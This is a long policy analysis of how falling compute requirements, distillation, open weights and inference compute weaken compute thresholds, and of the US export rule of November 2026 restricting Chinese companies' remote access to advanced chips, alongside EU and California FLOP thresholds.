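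Some early measurements came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Training costs fell even faster because chips also became cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Only gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken a legal threshold set in FLOP, although cheaper chips also help a developer with a fixed budget.

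### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

For language models, the usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to three. The estimate comes from fitting a scaling law to results for 231 models on how well each predicted standard collections of text. In this law, each parameter and each training token counts for more as the years pass.

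This estimate covers only pretraining, and only the period before the first reasoning models. It also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, says this assumption is false. It cites Parker Whitfill, who argued that the true rate could be much slower or faster.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They assumed this relationship:

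capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained models of several sizes with the same recipe within each generation. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

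The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The original Llama models imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 implies 4, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. Including statistical error, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). For each of a range of scores on an index of ten tests, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that score, and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across the scores was a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores Scher judged to have the best data was a factor of 57 a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

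The weighted average depends heavily on one score, 45 points, for which the required compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. Grok-3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute. Discoveries made in that week can't explain so large a difference. Without this score, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold a year, while the median stays at about 16-fold.

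Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the December 2025 paper with Ho, raised further objections in the comments on Scher's post. Shah thinks the method overstates progress, because newer models are more closely tuned to the tests and more of them spend extra compute on reasoning when they answer. But he agrees that threefold a year is too low for catching up with an existing capability. Their forecasts are close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had just scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher expected some model to reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by September 2026, a twentyfold fall, and Shah expected 3 × 10^23, a thirteenfold fall. Apparently no one has published a check of either forecast.

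The estimates differ partly because they address different questions. A leading laboratory wants to know how much further better methods will take it with the compute it has, while a follower wants to know how little compute it needs to repeat the leader's results using published work and the stronger model's answers. Ho and Denain's team excluded models they knew were distilled. Scher included them, which makes more sense for judging a compute limit, because a follower that succeeds with help has still got around the limit.

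Other figures mostly fall between these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though its author warns that the number might change from day to day.

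### How long a fixed limit holds

Suppose a government forbids a developer to train with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the capability that worries it first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26, like Grok 4. The compute needed has to fall by a factor of 50 before the developer can reach that capability within the limit:

years = log(50) ÷ log(yearly factor)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
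|---|---|---|
| 3 times | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3.6 |
| 6 times | Ho and Denain's central estimate | 2.2 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.7 |
| 16 times | Scher's median | 1.4 |
| 60 times | Scher's weighted average, rounded | just under 1 |

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $14 million, compared with about $700 million for the original run.

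The calculation makes three uncertain assumptions: that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, that the follower learns of the improvements or finds equivalents, and that test scores track the capability the government worries about. The wait also depends on the starting point, and the first developer to reach a capability may have used more compute than it needed. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4 within about a month using far less compute, an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Starting from that figure, the wait is only 1.7 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about eight months if it improves 16-fold.

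A government could lower the threshold each year to keep up, and *The Closing Window* (2026) says it would have to if developers could train catastrophically dangerous models below the threshold. But if the compute needed fell tenfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 10^24 within two years. That is less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and many more developers would then have to report their runs. *The Closing Window* also warns that dangerous training could eventually move to small, unmonitored clusters, and that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough for such training.

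One server with eight H100s can do about 10^23 FLOP in a year. For that to be enough to train a model as capable as Grok 4, the compute needed would have to fall 5,000-fold. This would take nearly eight years if the requirement fell 3-fold each year, and less than four if it fell 10-fold. These estimates are much less reliable than the dates in the table because they assume that gains found on huge clusters carry over to a single server.

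### Do smaller developers get the same gains?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. They replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

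Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had risen 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold.

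If this is right, better algorithms have helped developers with a lot of compute far more than those with little. The developers with more compute may also be the only ones who can discover such improvements, because a method that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small trial. Gundlach and colleagues add that restricting compute might therefore slow algorithmic progress.

Their finding also makes the table above less reliable. As long as developers keep building larger transformers, progress measured against an LSTM can look rapid even if nobody invents anything new, while progress measured against a modern transformer could be zero. Grok 4's successors have to improve on the methods of 2025, and a rate of progress measured from 2012 doesn't guarantee that they will.

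But the compute needed for a given capability has fallen among recent models too. As a check on the 60-fold rate, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later and did better on most tests, with about a tenth of the training compute. Both are transformers, so the change of design that dominates Gundlach's results can't explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from reasoning, which makes the newer model write much longer answers and cost more to run.

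The experiments were also very small, and the largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI describes the extrapolation from them, across about five orders of magnitude, as heroic. A developer limited to 10^25 FLOP is small compared with xAI, but its runs would be a billion times larger than the ones that showed a 20-fold gain. Nobody has shown that it would gain much less than a developer using 10^26 FLOP.

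*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large runs but suggests another reason: developers were scaling up, so they looked for methods that work at large scale. If so, developers who can't get more chips might look for methods that suit small clusters, and find some. DeepSeek's work on the H800 fits this explanation, though one company is limited evidence. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that followers would catch up more slowly if leaders kept their improvements secret, but would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

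Much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better data. If efficiency rises 10 times a year, Epoch AI's rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released nearly six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain by architecture alone, because the two models are not that different. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have gained more from filtering their text and generating new text for the tasks they care about.

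*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the effect of newer models, from GPT-2 to Olmo 2, with that of newer datasets. The older dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick text that improves models. Better data accounts for most progress between 2019 and 2024, according to what Patel and Han call a naive reading of the result.

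This both helps and hinders a follower. Anyone can download UltraFineWeb and use it at whatever scale they can afford. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data, including exercises for reinforcement learning. They have no reason to give this data away.

### Why the leaders stay ahead, and when it doesn't help

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes both the access effect and a "performance effect". Better methods let a small developer reach an old capability with less compute, but they also let a large developer reach a higher one with the compute it already has. Suppose three developers with different budgets all want a capability that none can yet reach. As efficiency rises, the largest reaches it first, then the middle one, and then the smallest, by which time the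 largest has moved on to a higher one.

The largest developers also keep buying chips. Their training compute grows fivefold a year while efficiency triples, so each year a leader's runs become equivalent to using 15 times as much compute with the old methods. A follower with a fixed number of chips gains only the threefold improvement in efficiency. After two years, the leader's advantage in compute is 25 times what it was, and unpublished methods would add to its lead.

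Extra compute helps less once a task is nearly solved. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute would gain almost nothing on this task. But where developers compete directly, as in share trading, even a slightly better system can be very valuable.

The performance effect is a good reply to the know-how claim if a government mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead of a rival's, because followers may reach last year's capability with less compute and still be behind. But it fails when a fixed level of capability is dangerous. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it would be just as dangerous in 2028, even if someone else had a better model by then. In that case, the risk depends on how many people can reach that level, and efficiency gains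 raise that number every year.

Pilz, Heim and Brown recognise this. They expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest developers, which would give governments and companies some time to prepare. For example, a leading developer could use its better model to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. But they warn that attackers may have such a large advantage in biotechnology that a better model doesn't help defenders enough. They conclude that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". According to the table above, that time is one to four years.

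Some dangerous capabilities may never need a large training run. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Specialised tools for designing biological agents could need similarly little compute, which would put them below any plausible limit.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A follower can also save compute by distillation, which uses a stronger model's answers as training data. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, though the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore helps a follower approach an existing model's capabilities, but it isn't by itself a way to build a better model.

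American developers say that Chinese companies do this on a large scale without permission. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Feng reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

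Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July, before Anthropic's report, that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both claims could be partly true, since a company can improve its architecture and also train on another model's answers. Anthropic's figure is its own count of suspicious traffic. It does not measure how many of the answers were used in training or how much they helped.

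Still, 200 million exchanges is enough to matter. It would be about 250 times the roughly 800,000 worked examples DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's training, although the exchanges would be divided among several companies. The total is small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, which fits Kyle Chan's view, quoted by Feng, that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training and the releases between flagship models.

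Some evidence suggests that blocking distillation works. Unnamed sources told Reuters that safeguards against it have slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. One of them said Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is true, a developer that protects its own model mostly sends followers to other models, and they can keep collecting answers as long as any strong model is easy to use.

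### Starting from open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of its pretraining run for free. Fine-tuning, which is further training to change what the model does, typically takes less than 1% of the pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 64 H100s could do in about 15 days for about $46,000. A cloud provider would have no reason to notice a customer of that size.

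Further training can improve a finished base model considerably, as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning showed in mathematics. Developers also reuse existing models to save on pretraining. The Business Times reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. Even a smaller gain than the company claims would be valuable to a developer short of chips.

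A limit on new training runs comes too late for any capability already released in this way. It still affects later capabilities, because open models trail the leading models by some months, and training the next open model takes compute.

### Spending compute when the model is used

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work for longer on each question, by writing out its reasoning at length or producing many answers and selecting the best. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pretraining compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites another estimate, that using 10 to 100 times more compute for training reduces the compute needed to use the model by about a factor of ten. This implies that a developer without enough compute for the larger training run could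 make up for it on some tasks by using about ten times as much compute on every answer.

That is a large expense for a chatbot with millions of users, but it may be trivial for somebody who wants a single dangerous answer. Scher points to research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argues that whether a model can do a task at all matters more than how long it takes. Shah accepts this for tasks that cheap, but thinks the cost of use matters for the hardest tasks that are economically useful today.

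*Beyond Training* (2026) treats extra compute used when running a model as a loophole in training thresholds, separate from better algorithms. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting this compute in any measure of a model's power. That would be fairer than counting training compute alone, but when training ends, a regulator can't know how long users will run the model on each task. *Beyond Training* also warns that a rule identifying powerful models by the compute used to run them would become outdated, just as training thresholds do.

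Training compute can be a poor guide to capability. GPT-5 is better than GPT-4.5, although its final training run probably used less compute. GPT-5's estimated total is also below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California law, while the similarly capable Grok 4 exceeds that threshold about fivefold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who concluded from similar trends in 2024, before these models existed, that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that thresholds fixed in law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

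Hooker's criticism is strong against a law that uses the same compute threshold for years to decide which models are dangerous, but weaker against a government that only wants to know who is running the largest computations or to limit a rival's supply of chips. A developer that uses a smaller final training run still needs chips for its experiments, and one that replaces training with longer reasoning needs them for that reasoning.

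## What have governments required of those who rent out compute?

Cloud providers in the United States still appear to have no general duty to find out who is training a large model on their chips. The federal government proposed such a duty in 2024, and California's legislature passed one the same year, but neither took effect. The main American restriction on rental is now a November 2026 export rule that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad.

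### Two attempts at a general duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and required owners of very large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it could do 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at their sixteen-bit peak. Nobody was known to have a cluster that size until xAI built Colossus 1, nearly a year later.

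The order also told the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers, and the department published a proposal in January 2024. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was close to the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim had proposed, but it left out American customers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposal could have survived because it rested partly on an order Trump had signed in 2021, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule.

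California's Senate Bill 1047 went further by covering domestic customers as well as foreign ones. It would have required anyone operating a cluster of the size in Biden's order to check the identity and business purpose of each customer renting enough compute to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and to ask whether the customer meant to train one. The operator would also have needed a way to shut down that customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold, which he thought would give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, which left out the duties on cluster operators.

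### Why renting out chips was not an export

Export law offered another way to reach foreign customers, but BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. American export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border or change hands abroad. If a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

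In October 2023, when BIS asked for advice on cloud access, which Heim and Egan gave, it wrote that China might use rented computing to undermine the limits on chip sales and that the agency was still considering how to respond. Mondaq's May 2025 article *Throwing Away The Toaster* took this to mean that the existing rules did not cover rental.

BIS made its first serious attempt to close the gap in January 2025 with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a government licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and sorted countries into tiers with different allowances. It also put the parameters of some advanced models under export control. This let BIS presume that certain cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an illegal export, because the customer would take the trained model home even though the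 chips never moved.

Chip companies and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq notes that its top tier left out friendly countries such as Iceland and Israel. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also warned in a policy statement issued at the same time that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction. The warning gave chip sellers a reason to ask questions, but it did not limit how much compute a data centre could rent out, or to whom.

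BIS also attached a condition on remote use to some direct chip sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allowed case-by-case approval of exports of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, provided that the buyers screened anyone who used the chips remotely.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove the legal obstacle by letting BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about it on 18 November. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

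### How the November 2026 rule gets round the obstacle

BIS went ahead without the new statute. BIS (2026) announced its rule on 15 November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The rule is an "interim final rule", so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, while BIS was still collecting comments.

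The rule regulates chips according to their intended use. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. It also covers foreign-made chips that are subject to American export law, and building the chips into a foreign product does not exempt them.

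The rule can also apply to chips that have already been delivered. Suppose a Japanese company buys 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. Although the chips stay in Japan, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. The operator must get the licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. An American company running the same data centre in Japan would need one too.

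BIS considers applications case by case and allows none of the usual licence exceptions. If a buyer receives chips without a licence, the seller must tell them that a later change of use would need one, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

Two other parts of the rule deal with ways around the limit. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. No licence is needed if the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports each month. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make chips they designed.

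### What the limit allows

The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". BIS works out a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit, as would 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s.

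The largest permitted number, 757 H100s, would cost about $13 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they can do

757 × 4 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year.

| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 (estimate) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7 months |
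| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 13 months |
| GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 years |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 10 years |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 52 years |

Newer chips don't change these times much, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. Training at lower precision can shorten them. An H100 does eight-bit operations twice as fast as sixteen-bit ones, but each has half as many bits, so the chip's TPP is the same for both. A developer that managed to do all its training with eight-bit numbers could in principle halve the times in the table.

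A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough compute in one place to repeat the best-known Chinese training run of 2024, but not enough to approach the scale of the leading American runs. The allowance is roughly 10^25 FLOP a year, and developers can do more with it as training methods improve. If efficiency improves at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, a year's allowance would be enough to match Grok 4 in under two years, and the run itself would take another year.

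WilmerHale calls the new rule's threshold "notably low". Heim and Egan's 2023 proposal was much looser. It would have barred only companies on the Entity List, and only from runs of 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 40 times as many H100s over 90 days as the new rule allows. The AI Diffusion Rule was also looser in one respect, because it let a company export 26.9 million TPP to each customer every year without a licence.

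Because the limit is on capacity, a provider only has to count the chips that Chinese customers can use, whatever they use them for. The rule also applies to a Chinese company that wants 2,000 chips to run a chatbot for customers in Europe and has no plans to train a model.

The main exception is for recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The limit doesn't apply to computing power that a data centre provides only for tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products or content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. Someone therefore has to check what the chips are doing, at least for customers who claim the exception, and this is harder than the checks described earlier. Companies also train recommendation systems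 on large clusters, so a power meter that detects training can't show which kind of model the customer is building.

### Several customers and several sites

The 12 million limit applies to the total for all the restricted companies that a data centre serves. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed it.

Dividing the chips among buildings doesn't help if the buildings are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and adds that digital links count. Most large cloud companies connect their data centres in a similar way. The firm therefore suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they provide to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

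The clause works less well against a developer that rents from unconnected operators. The developer could rent 750 H100s from each of 16 providers, or 12,000 in total. Even if training across 16 sites needed 1.7 times as much compute, as Epoch AI's figures imply, it could match a centralised run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over 13 months. BIS could argue that the sites became linked once they started sharing one training run. But a supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and each operator would see only its own 750 chips. The rule doesn't create a system for combining the operators' records.

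A second test may apply to smaller data centres. Since October 2023 BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says this has always included chips for a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the compute. BIS mentions no minimum size for this test. If BIS is right, a Chinese company that wants 750 H100s has to rent them in a data centre with at least 1,500.

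### Who has to check the customers

The rule puts the first duty to ask questions on the chip seller. Before shipping to a foreign data centre, the seller is supposed to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, and whether companies or people in the restricted countries own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. BIS included ownership to stop companies avoiding the limit "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

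This gives the data centre a strong reason to check its customers, because careful sellers won't supply one that doesn't. The American government gets something like a know-your-customer rule in countries where it has no authority over cloud companies. It doesn't need those countries to pass a law, which was the hardest part of earlier proposals. The arrangement works only as long as the chips that data centres want to buy contain American technology.

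Shell companies and middlemen are harder to deal with. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the phrase "for an entity" in the new rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre in Tokyo might therefore have to ask a Singaporean start-up which companies buy its models. The start-up may not want to say, and the data centre has few ways to check the answer.

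### Chips already in use for Chinese customers

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

It is less clear what law they would be breaking. The Japanese company in the example changed the use of its chips, which BIS calls a transfer. But a data centre that keeps serving the same Chinese customer with the same chips hasn't changed their use. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition such a licence would lift, or properly define the "significant" amount of compute that makes one necessary.

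In practice, the threat of losing access to new chips may be enough to make data centres comply. A data centre cut off by the US Bureau of Industry and Security can keep the chips it has, but it would soon fall behind competitors that can buy new ones. The threat would be weaker against an operator that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out or expects to switch to Huawei's.

### Are data centres in the United States covered?

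The rule doesn't cover chips installed in Texas, because it applies only to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. National Law Review concludes that the rule "does not by its terms reach" computing power rented from a facility in the United States.

On paper, then, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas but not 1,000 in Tokyo. An American provider might still refuse for fear of breaking other rules, such as those on military use and on companies that BIS has listed by name. The US government may also find it easier to learn about a customer in Texas, since it can order an American provider to hand over records. But nothing has replaced the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to identify such foreign customers.

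### Lawyers' objections

The broadest objection to the rule is that BIS lacks the power to issue it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control items, and WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to extend that control to a service foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. The firm adds that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also describes the rule as extending controls to services provided through controlled items.

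BIS's position is strongest on the part of the rule that requires a licence for new chips bound for a data centre with Chinese customers, because governments have long refused to allow exports for particular uses. Controlling a change of use after delivery is a little further from that practice, though BIS's regulations already counted a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. Requiring data centres to seek permission to continue what they were already doing is the hardest part to justify. A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's rules from most of the usual grounds for a legal challenge.

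Lawyers have most sharply criticised BIS's claim that its 2023 control always covered data centres with a Chinese company as main user. If it did, many operators have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS now advises them to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea of a prohibition that existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims "contestable". In October 2023, BIS said it was still considering how to respond to rental, which is hard to reconcile with a control that already covered it. Earlier guidance also told genuine data centre operators that they need not stop using their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. BIS has a better case where someone built a data centre for a single Chinese tenant, since those chips can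 naturally be described as "for" the tenant. That description is much less natural when the tenant uses 51% of a building and other companies use the rest.

The remaining complaints are practical. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on companies throughout the supply chain, and Morrison Foerster suggests that industry raise the size of the limit and how linked sites are added up with BIS. BIS issued guidance on 1 December and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

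### Laws that use compute to decide who has duties

The European Union and California also have legal thresholds measured in FLOP, but they use them as a quick way to identify developers whose models might be dangerous, not to limit anyone's compute.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is not capable enough to pose such a risk. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, and can apply the same duties to a model below it.

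California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish basic information about new models. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Neither law requires anything of the company that supplied the chips. The developer counts its own compute and reports its own model, so a government relying on these laws would have little chance of finding a developer that did not report. Cloud providers' records could reveal such a developer, and Senate Bill 1047 would have required providers to keep them.

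Falling compute requirements affect these thresholds differently from the export rule. A developer that reaches a dangerous capability with 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the European presumption until the Commission notices and designates the model. If that developer were Chinese and renting from a single foreign data centre, the export rule would still limit it to 757 H100s, however good its methods were.

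### Could a government withhold compute from its own developers?

No law now in force in the United States appears to have been written to let the government stop an American company from renting or using chips for a training run. The November rule concerns foreign data centres and foreign customers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars that a run like Grok 4's costs, but it can't take away the developer's chips.

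The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden's order used as the basis for its reporting duties, may be the closest thing to a power to stop a training run. The Act has let presidents direct scarce materials and services towards national defence, and a president might claim that this includes AI chips. The president could then give the chips to someone else because the country needs them more. That power would fit badly with a decision that nobody should carry out a particular run, and no president has tried to use the Act for that purpose.

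The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawal happens after training, and the developer could keep using the model internally or offer it elsewhere.

China's government has withheld compute from its own developers by privately telling companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. It did this to build up domestic chipmakers, and it relied on these instructions rather than a published law on training runs. American officials do not routinely give companies such orders, so an American developer's access to rented chips depends mainly on its contract with the provider. The provider can suspend access on any grounds in that contract, and neither party has to tell the government.

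## What happened when Chinese developers could rent the chips they could not import?

Chinese developers have had the published recipe all along, while their access to chips has changed several times. Their record is therefore the closest thing to a test of the compute claim and the know-how claim. The United States barred exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through overseas affiliates. It did not limit rental in general until November 2026, so for about three years Chinese companies could legally use chips abroad that they could not import.

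Many Chinese developers rented computing power in South-East Asia, typically by signing a lease with a non-Chinese firm that owned the data centre and its chips. In 2025, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their latest language models this way (The Irish Times, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*). Offshore training had grown since April of that year, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. But China doesn't let its technology companies take private data abroad, so any training on a Chinese client's own records still had to happen in China.

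Chinese companies probably rented chips inside the United States too, though there is much less information about this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks they preferred other countries because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily on their own territory.

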